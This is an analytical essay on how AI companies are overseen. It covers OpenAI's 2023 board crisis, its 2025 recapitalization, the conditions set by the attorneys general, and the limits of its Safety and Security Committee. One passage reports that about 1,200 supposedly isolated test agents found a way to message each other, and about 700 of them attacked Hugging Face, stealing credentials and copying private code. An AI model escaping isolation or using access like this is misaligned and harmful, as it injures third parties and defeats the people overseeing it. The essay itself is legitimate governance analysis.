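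Some governments have also used independence to bind their successors, which fits Seip's remark about politicians. Augusto Pinochet's military government in Chile made the central bank autonomous in late 1989, a few months before it handed power to an elected president.

Central banks whose independence works in practice come close to meeting all five conditions. They have their own economists, long terms of office, direct control of interest rates and a reputation that depends on one published number. AI companies have no equivalent of that number. If the goal is to make AI "benefit humanity", an overseer and a chief executive who disagree can each defend almost any decision.

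### When failures are rare

Inflation figures come out every month, so a central bank soon learns whether it is missing its target. Disasters are rarer, and a long run without one is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to think. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of disaster, the chance of *n* safe attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the highest risk still reasonably consistent with a perfect record.

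| Perfect record | Highest risk consistent with it |
|---|---|
| 5,500 naval reactor-years | 1 in 1,800 per year |
| 87 shuttle flights between the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents | 1 in 30 per flight |
| 20 releases of AI models (invented example) | 1 in 7 per release |

Shuttle managers treated earlier flights that had survived foam strikes as evidence that foam was safe. Even 87 successful flights could not rule out a 3 percent chance of losing the next crew. AI companies have far fewer releases to learn from, and their risk probably isn't constant, because each new model is more capable than the last.

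Older industries collect reports of near misses. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs for the FAA. Pilots who report get some protection from penalties, and the FAA, which could punish them, doesn't receive their names. AI companies could report failed safety tests and minor incidents to an outside body on similar terms. That body would also need to act on the reports. The nuclear industry had a warning from an incident at the Davis-Besse plant more than a year before the Three Mile Island accident, but didn't act on it in time.

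## OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted against him gave up their seats. Several of the people involved later testified in Musk's lawsuit, so this attempt to remove the head of a frontier AI company is unusually well documented.

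### The board's powers

In March 2019 OpenAI, until then purely a nonprofit, moved most of its staff into a new company that could raise money from investors. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, whose main legal duty was to OpenAI's charter and its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this duty came first, even if they lost their whole stake.

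Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the company, and only those without stakes could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman originally took no equity to help keep the board's majority independent, according to *Sam Altman says he doesn't need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* (Robison, 2023). His only financial interest, which he called "immaterial", was indirect, through the startup investor Y Combinator. The rules on stakes did not address nonfinancial motives. Altman said he still got "a lot of selfish benefit" from the job, such as influence and an interesting life, and his mentor Paul Graham had suggested another motive, "that he likes power".

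Microsoft, the largest investor, had put in billions of dollars but had no seat on the nonprofit's board, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. When an interviewer asked Altman in June 2023 whether the world should trust him, he replied that nobody should trust any one person with this technology, and that he had no supervoting shares. "The board can fire me. I think that's important," he added, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*.

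In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, Altman said that by November the board had shrunk from nine members to six in about a year because the directors could not agree on whom to add. Three of the six worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. They could not remove Altman unless an insider joined them. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

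### From dismissal to return

On Friday 17 November, the other directors dismissed Altman on a video call and published the news as soon as it ended. In a later essay, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI #10*, Altman wrote that he was in a Las Vegas hotel room and had no warning. In its statement (OpenAI, 2023), the board said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but it gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to keep his job. He quit that day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported three more departures, including the director of research. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard about the dismissal only a minute before the public did.

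Altman says he accepted the decision at first and began planning a new research project. That evening OpenAI's executives told him they were going to fight the decision. On Saturday morning, by his account, two directors called to ask whether he would discuss coming back.

That weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and putting Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were much more open to it. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. OpenAI had already announced in 2019 that it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values in order to avoid a dangerous race, even if its investors got nothing.

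The crisis also threatened a sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The sale had been in its final stages, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023).

On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate. Murati had moved to rehire him, Fortune (2023) reported, but the directors replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Altman had understood that a deal for his return was nearly done, and he later called this "real deception", according to Quartz. Microsoft then offered jobs in a new research subsidiary to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow them.

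On Monday employees sent the board a letter demanding that it resign and bring back Altman and Brockman. They also wanted Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, as independent directors, according to Mobile World Live's *OpenAI staff threaten mass exodus*. They told the directors "you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and warned that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, as InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reported. Tech Monitor (2023) reported an early count of 505 signatures from about 700 employees. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees, or 97 percent, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal and now apologized for it. Investors were looking into legal action, but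 D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner did not give in.

The board gave way late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive under a new board of Taylor, former US Treasury Secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the share sale was back on track, with investors due to buy up to $1 billion of stock, or possibly more. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, and neither Altman nor Brockman regained a seat at first. On 29 November, Altman and Taylor told staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that Microsoft would have a nonvoting observer on the board. Altman added that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

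### Why the directors acted

Toner gave her first detailed public account in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied. She said that the directors learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

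In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. She said that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board (Fortune, 2024). By then, she said, the board was already seriously discussing whether to fire him. Testifying at the 2026 trial, she attributed the firing to "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than to a single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

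At the request of the three outside directors, Sutskever had set out much of the case against Altman in a 52-page memo. He began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He recommended dismissing Altman. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email and did not show it to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear" if he heard of them.

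OpenAI's lawyer showed that Sutskever had checked little of his memo. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior, but he had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with another executive, and he never asked that executive about it. He also accused Altman of lying to Murati about a company lawyer's view of whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed an internal safety review. He had not spoken to that lawyer and did not know whether the review had taken place. As far as he knew, nobody on the board had talked to the witnesses he had named. He said he had not since learned any facts that changed his view, but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

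At the trial, Murati supported part of the memo, testifying that Altman told one person one thing and told another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). McCauley said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, so they have reason to defend their decision. Sutskever now runs a competing company, but when he testified he also had a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Testimony that hurt Altman was therefore partly against Sutskever's own interest. The four witnesses broadly agree, but their accounts are not independent, because part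 of what the directors knew came from Sutskever, who got much of it from Murati.

### The case for Altman

Altman denies that he lied. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that he told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings. He attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

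OpenAI has answers to some of Toner's examples. Taylor and Summers replied to her in 2024 that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. This makes it more plausible that Altman did not think the release needed the board's attention. They also wrote that they had found him "highly forthcoming" during six months of almost daily contact with the company. OpenAI said it had put the fund in Altman's name as a temporary arrangement, because this was the quickest way to start it, and that he had no financial interest in it. If so, he had no money to gain from keeping quiet about the fund, but the directors still needed to know about it to judge his independence for themselves.

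Sutskever also said in his deposition that he thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for Toner to publish her paper while she was an OpenAI director, and that at one point he supported asking her to leave the board. Altman could therefore have had a legitimate reason to want her gone, whether or not he lied to other directors about it.

The new board asked Taylor and Summers to oversee an outside review. In December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings the following March. The lawyers found that a breakdown in trust had led to Altman's dismissal, not concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. The old board had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important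 partners, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. The lawyers concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new directors expressed full confidence in Altman, who rejoined the board.

These findings support Altman's complaint that the process was unfair, but they leave open whether he misled the directors. The lawyers concluded that the board's original statement accurately described its reasons, which means the directors sincerely thought he had not been candid. Finding that his conduct did not require dismissal is much weaker than finding that dismissal was unreasonable. The finding about safety is also compatible with Toner's account, because directors who know of no dangerous product may still decide they cannot rely on the chief executive to tell them about one.

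OpenAI did not publish the full report, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), so outsiders can't check how well the evidence supports the summary. Taylor and Summers also owed their seats to the agreement that brought Altman back. But Altman says the old directors themselves suggested Summers, and Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt either man's independence.

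Musk lost the trial because he had sued too late, so it did not settle the matter. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that no nonprofit board should accept a chief executive who releases a model without a safety review and falsely says it did not need one. But Musk was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and Schizer's opinion assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove those facts.

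### The five conditions

The directors had too little information. McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed, which made the directors dependent on Altman, whom they were supposed to supervise. When they stopped trusting him, they turned to two of his senior colleagues and checked little of what they heard. They also misjudged how people would react to his firing. Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way", and the WilmerHale lawyers found that the directors had not expected to destabilize the company.

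The board was independent enough of Altman to reach a conclusion he strongly opposed. The rules on financial stakes probably helped, since the three outside directors held no equity. But the three could act only because several fellow directors had left and an insider had turned against Altman. OpenAI's lawyer suggested that Toner had ties to a competitor. She had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei. Sutskever recalled that Toner was the director most in favor of merging with Anthropic. This does not show that she was acting on Anthropic's behalf, and Karnofsky had himself sat on OpenAI's board in 2019. But her critics could reasonably ask whether she was independent of Altman's rivals.

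Nobody seriously disputed the board's legal authority to dismiss Altman, but the board could not stop employees from resigning or Microsoft from hiring them. OpenAI's value lay largely in its staff and the computing power that Microsoft supplied, neither of which the board controlled.

The directors also had a motive to act, since the outside directors would not lose money if the company's value fell. At a meeting after the dismissal, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. Her answer had some basis in the company's rules, because investors had signed agreements that put the mission above their money. But Sutskever thought she was "definitely" wrong in these circumstances. He testified that he changed sides to keep the company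 from being destroyed, and that he had not been worried about his equity.

The check failed most clearly on durability. The dismissal lasted four days, and three of the four directors who voted for it lost their seats. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Altman testified that he had made the old board's departure a condition of his return and wanted a new one that was "stable" and "would work with me". The new board later created an anonymous hotline for employees and strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy. A hotline could give future directors better information, but it would not help them keep their seats if employees again threatened to resign en masse.

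### Whether the check was too weak

Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI #13* that Altman proved the board could not fire him and that he in effect fired the board. Altman conceded part of this in March 2024, when he said that the board had the "legal ability to fire me" but that "in practice, it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure". Questioned by OpenAI's lawyer at the trial, Altman pointed out that the old directors formally rehired him and appointed their successors. But they did so while almost all of OpenAI's employees were threatening to leave.

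Microsoft's offer made this threat much stronger. Employees who threaten to resign usually risk losing their income, but these employees could take jobs at Microsoft. Many also had money at stake in OpenAI. If current employees had sold the whole $1 billion of stock in equal amounts, each would have received about $1.3 million.

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff also left the directors with little to gain by holding out. If the staff had moved, Altman would have led many of the same people with no nonprofit board above him. The directors could have kept their authority over OpenAI but would have lost nearly all their influence over the work they were meant to supervise. A board with complete control under its charter is still weak if the staff can continue their work elsewhere without it.

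### Whether the directors used it badly

There is also strong evidence that the directors handled the dismissal badly. Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced". The directors relied on a memo they had hardly checked and publicly accused Altman without giving evidence. Their interim chief executive was trying to rehire him within two days. The directors also gave Microsoft no time to hear their reasons before it had to protect an investment worth billions.

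The directors who removed Altman acted in secret because he might have found a way to stop a long inquiry if he had known about it. But they could have hired a law firm to check the memo confidentially, then suspended Altman while the firm interviewed witnesses and heard his side. They could also have found a successor who supported his removal before announcing it.

Better evidence might not have been enough. Sutskever wrote the memo and Murati supplied most of its screenshots, yet both signed the letter asking for Altman's return. If the two executives who knew the accusations best preferred his return to the risk of losing the company, other employees might well have felt the same after reading all the evidence. More careful directors would have had a better chance of persuading Microsoft not to offer jobs to Altman and OpenAI's employees, but they would still have depended on its cooperation.

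### Whether employees and investors rightly checked the board

A third view is that the board itself needed restraining. Altman pointed out that a nonprofit's directors don't really answer to anyone but themselves unless other rules are in place. Four people had removed the head of a major company without hearing his side, and they seemed ready to let the company collapse. Employees knew OpenAI from the inside, and almost all of them objected. In Hurwicz's terms, employees and investors completed a circle of guards by watching the directors who watched Altman.

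The number of signatures overstates how many employees thought the directors were wrong about Altman. According to Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Other employees may have signed to protect their shares or because everyone around them had. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Most of the staff had not seen the memo, so they judged the board's conduct without knowing its evidence.

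Employees and investors would have had much the same financial reasons to object if the directors had been right. If the board had stopped a profitable model because it was dangerous, the share price would probably have fallen, and Microsoft would still have wanted to protect its investment. People with large financial stakes may overrule a responsible board as well as restrain a reckless one. This is why OpenAI had asked them to agree in advance that its mission came before their returns, but that agreement did little to protect the board when the two seemed to conflict.

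The best explanation combines the first two readings. The directors made serious mistakes that helped turn people against them, but even a well-run dismissal would have needed the support of people with strong reasons to refuse it. The third reading is right that the board should have answered to somebody, but employees about to sell shares and the company's largest investor were poorly placed to judge whether the board was serving humanity.

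### Altman's exception

Altman had said it was important that the board could fire him, and when it did, he at first went along with the decision. He later told Lex Fridman that he "clearly did fight it" and could explain why that was acceptable. He may have been right to fight the decision, particularly since two directors had asked him about returning. But he was judging his own case, with his job and years of work at stake, and he found a reason why this dismissal should not stand.

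A personal rule never to remove overseers for using their authority would have barred Altman from making the directors' departure a condition of his return. He could still have accepted an invitation to return, argued that the directors were mistaken or left for Microsoft. He says that he did not think he could work with the old board again, and few chief executives would have wanted to. That is a strong practical reason for an exception, but leaders whose boards have just dismissed them will nearly always have such a reason.

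### The limits of a single case

The calculation used earlier for perfect safety records also applies to a single failure. If a board's decision to dismiss its chief executive holds with probability *s*, the chance of a reversal is 1 − *s*, which is above 5 percent unless *s* is at least 95 percent. One reversed dismissal therefore rules out only the possibility that such decisions almost always hold.

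Several of the circumstances may also be unlikely to recur. Altman was popular with his staff, Microsoft was ready to hire all of them, and a large share sale was weeks from closing. No comparable company's board has tried to remove a less popular leader, or to remove a leader when no share sale was pending. If the WilmerHale lawyers are right, the directors were not trying to stop an unsafe product, so the case is only indirect evidence of how OpenAI would have reacted if the board had halted a release.

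Nobody knows how many employees would have carried out their threat to leave. On Monday the remaining directors were prepared to test it, according to a person quoted by The Irish Times who had direct knowledge of the negotiations, but they settled the next day.

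## OpenAI's restructuring and the attorneys general's conditions

On 27 December 2024, just over a year after its board failed to remove Altman, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the company (OpenAI, 2024). Its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) and run the business. The nonprofit would exchange its control for shares and hire staff to do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

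### The plan and its reversal

OpenAI said it needed the change to raise money. In 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI. By 2024 major companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI's investors wanted ordinary shares instead of capped returns. OpenAI also objected that its existing structure did not let the board directly consider investors' interests, though investors had agreed to this when they invested.

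Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the restructuring plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He worried that a well-funded nonprofit alongside the public benefit corporation would leave the corporation too free to become a "normal company".

In April 2025 a campaign called Not For Private Gain, which included former OpenAI employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. Its *An Open Letter* asked why safeguards that Altman had described to Congress as important in 2023 had become obstacles by 2024. The executives' answer, that OpenAI needed capital, may be true. But the restructuring would also have freed them from an overseer that could overrule them for the sake of the mission, so outsiders had good reason to check that answer.

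The attorneys general could set conditions on the restructuring because OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit with assets in California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She opened a review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

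On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Its chair, Bret Taylor, said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general. Ten days later, OpenAI (2025) maintained in a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it was complying fully with the law.

OpenAI's leaders may have had another reason to want a nonprofit with special voting rights. In February 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering such rights to protect itself from a hostile takeover by Musk. Voting rights that let a nonprofit restrain a company's leaders can also protect those leaders from outside investors. The nonprofit can act as a restraint only if its directors are willing to oppose the leaders.

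The May announcement did not explain what control would involve. Not For Private Gain replied that OpenAI had apparently not decided whether the nonprofit could fire the company's directors. It also warned that, without further terms, nobody could legally compel the new company to put the mission first.

### The recapitalization of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 percent stake in the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The restructuring removed the caps on investors' returns. Fortune (2025) reported that a new agreement with Microsoft also lifted a 2019 restriction on raising capital.

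The Foundation controls the company through separate Class N shares, which carry the right to appoint directors. Selling more stock reduces the Foundation's financial stake but not its control. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22 percent.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) judged the result much better than the first plan but weaker than the old structure. The table summarizes its comparison.

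| | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of management | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
| Outside enforcement of the mission | Attorneys general | Shareholders only | Attorneys general, over the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed conditions |
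| Nonprofit governs AGI once it exists | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 percent, plus all profits above the caps | About 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, plus a warrant |

The warrant will give the Foundation more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which is growth of about 16.6 percent a year. Not For Private Gain argues that this gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed when caution might serve the public better.

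The Foundation's ordinary shares create the same incentive. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares at the end of 2025, and made about $41 million in grants that year. If halting a release cut OpenAI's value by 5 percent, the Foundation would lose about $7 billion on paper, or about 170 times its grants for the year. The directors would not lose this money personally, but they could sincerely believe that halting a release would take money away from medical research.

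### What the attorneys general required

Bonta and Jennings agreed not to oppose the recapitalization in return for 20 concessions. The main terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware's are nearly the same.

Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, but Not For Private Gain points out that the company's charter lets shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. If votes matched the original stakes and the Foundation opposed a removal, the other shareholders would need 90 percent of their own votes, which they could not reach without Microsoft. Even if they succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacements. Investors are therefore unlikely to take over the board this way, though they could threaten an individual director with removal.

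On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule is stricter than the usual balancing duty of a PBC's directors. It does not cover other decisions where profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) remains a committee of the nonprofit's board. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when the model is within the company's own risk limits. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

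The company must give the nonprofit the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. This could be one of the most useful conditions because it would let the Safety and Security Committee hire its own experts without asking Altman for a budget.

The attorneys general also secured ways to monitor OpenAI. Under the California agreement, members of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its own rights. Bonta can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense. A court in San Francisco would settle any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

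Notice gives Bonta time to go to court, but he has no veto. The conditions on control last only as long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares, and the Foundation's board decides whether to keep them. Outsiders do not know exactly what the SSC can approve, because OpenAI has not published its contract with the committee or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

### Whether the committee uses its power

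Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that the SSC had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), he also testified that the committee had often caused delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that it had met no pushback. His testimony is the best evidence that the committee does more than approve finished decisions.

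This account is limited evidence because it comes from the committee's own chair and doesn't give the reasons for the delays. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has only asked for delays that did the company little harm. Nobody has publicly described a case in which the committee stopped a release that executives were determined to make.

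The committee faced a harder problem in the summer of 2026. While OpenAI was testing unreleased models, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were behind the attack.

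OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee the investigation, but it has not said whether the committee had heard about the earlier warnings. Employees who thought the activity was too minor to stop may have decided not to report it for the same reason. The committee's authority may also have been unclear. The California agreement lets it oversee both the development and release of models but explicitly authorizes it to halt only releases, and these models had not reached release.

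The committee also seems to have few people to help it find such problems. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. At the trial, Taylor called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The conditions entitle the nonprofit to ask for staff, but its directors must decide to do so.

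### Safety teams inside the company

Without its own staff, the SSC depends on what the company's safety teams find, and executives can reorganize those teams. In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

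Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never provided the promised share of computing power. The Decoder lists both men among several leading researchers who left warning that the company was putting growth ahead of safety.

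The promise would have become less valuable as OpenAI grew, even if the company had kept it. Twenty percent of a company's computing power today is only 4 percent once its total grows fivefold. More importantly, OpenAI had made the promise to an internal team that could not enforce it. The company's leaders had bound themselves, but nothing outside the company held them to the promise, so they could set it aside whenever they needed the computers for something else.

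Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI also disbanded its preparedness team in 2026. The team studies whether new models have dangerous abilities, and the company would not have needed the attorneys general's permission to disband it. The California agreement requires the nonprofit to tell Bonta before any material change to the SSC's authority, but not before changes to the company's own safety teams. Executives could therefore weaken the committee's main source of information while leaving its legal powers intact.

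Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, announced in July 2026 that he was leaving. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) described his departure as part of a larger change in leadership. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack later that month, but the timing alone does not show that the attack and his departure were connected.

OpenAI's written safety rules have also become less clear. Its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, makes an internal Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. In May 2026 the company also published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with laws in California and Europe. Not For Private Gain says that the new document leaves out the advisory group's role and mostly covers models released to the public. OpenAI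 kept the older framework in force, but California can fine the company for breaking the newer one, so executives have a stronger legal reason to follow the weaker document if the two differ.

### Overlapping boards

When the recapitalization closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the company's board. The company's directors answer to the Foundation, so these seven were responsible for supervising themselves. The attorneys general required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board.

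In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. On 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its own board and to the SSC. From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

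This meets Delaware's condition of having two such directors. California's condition is less clear. It requires "at least one current [nonprofit] director" besides the committee's chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, OpenAI should have moved one of them off the company's board. OpenAI had said that a second director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation. Instead it added a newcomer, so the share of Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board fell only from seven of eight to nine of eleven. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which is highly critical of the company, accepts that the appointment met the requirement but says it did not fulfill its intent.

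Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. In an earlier letter, Public Citizen cited the appointment of Adebayo Ogunlesi, a senior executive at the investment company BlackRock, as a sign that the nonprofit's main aim was profit.

Not For Private Gain also counted six directors with business ties to OpenAI among the ten in office before Christiano joined. For example, Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and Vélez and Vince run financial companies that are OpenAI customers. The attorneys general required most of the company's directors to be independent but let the company's board decide who qualifies, so directors are again making a decision about themselves. *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (Route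 Fifty, 2025) reports that OpenAI did not answer a request for details of how it would protect the Foundation's independence.

OpenAI says it uses overlapping boards "to avoid fragmented governance". This is a reasonable concern, because an entirely separate board might know only what executives chose to tell it. But the Danish evidence favors more separation between a foundation and the company it owns. Kolter and Christiano can attend the company's meetings without being among its directors, which gives them most of the information a company director would have, with less conflict of interest. OpenAI could extend this arrangement to more of the Foundation's directors.

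Taylor (2025) said in *Built to benefit everyone* that the recapitalization preserved the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure that OpenAI prioritized safety. Both men were defending a deal they had negotiated. Not For Private Gain, which had less reason to praise the deal, still thought the attorneys general might supervise OpenAI more actively than before, because they now had specific promises to enforce and regular meetings at which to ask about them.

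Kolter's two delays count against the strongest version of Weissman's claim, and Christiano's appointment gives the SSC a member who is willing to disagree with the company in public. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Two months later he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) also quotes him as saying of AI companies' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now." But he is one of eleven directors, and all except him and Kolter have duties to the company as well as to the nonprofit.

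None of the conditions deals with the threat of mass resignation that reversed Altman's dismissal in 2023. If the Foundation's directors tried to remove Altman again, they would have clearer legal powers than their predecessors but no obvious way to keep the staff.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk's case could have tested whether the restructuring was lawful. He claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust, which would require OpenAI to use the money for the public purpose he gave it for. He also claimed that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had broken this trust by building a business for private gain. OpenAI says it raised $137 million in cash donations as a nonprofit, less than a third of it from Musk.

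On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The finding did not bind the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, but she adopted it. Time limits on lawsuits protect people from defending decisions after memories have faded. Musk had known about OpenAI's plans for a for-profit company since 2017.

The court therefore never decided whether Musk's donations had created a trust or whether OpenAI had breached it. An appeals court would normally have to overturn the finding on timing before the trust claim could proceed. OpenAI won the case, but neither the verdict nor the attorneys general's agreements give the restructuring legal approval. Bonta promised not to object on condition that OpenAI's information was accurate, and he reserved all his rights.

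### Who can enforce the mission

OpenAI's mission is to benefit everyone, but the people a charity is meant to help usually can't sue its directors. A donor may have a claim in some circumstances, but Musk's failed lawsuit shows how easily such a claim can be lost before a court considers the charity's conduct. Musk also ran a rival AI company, so a ruling that protected OpenAI's mission would have helped his business.

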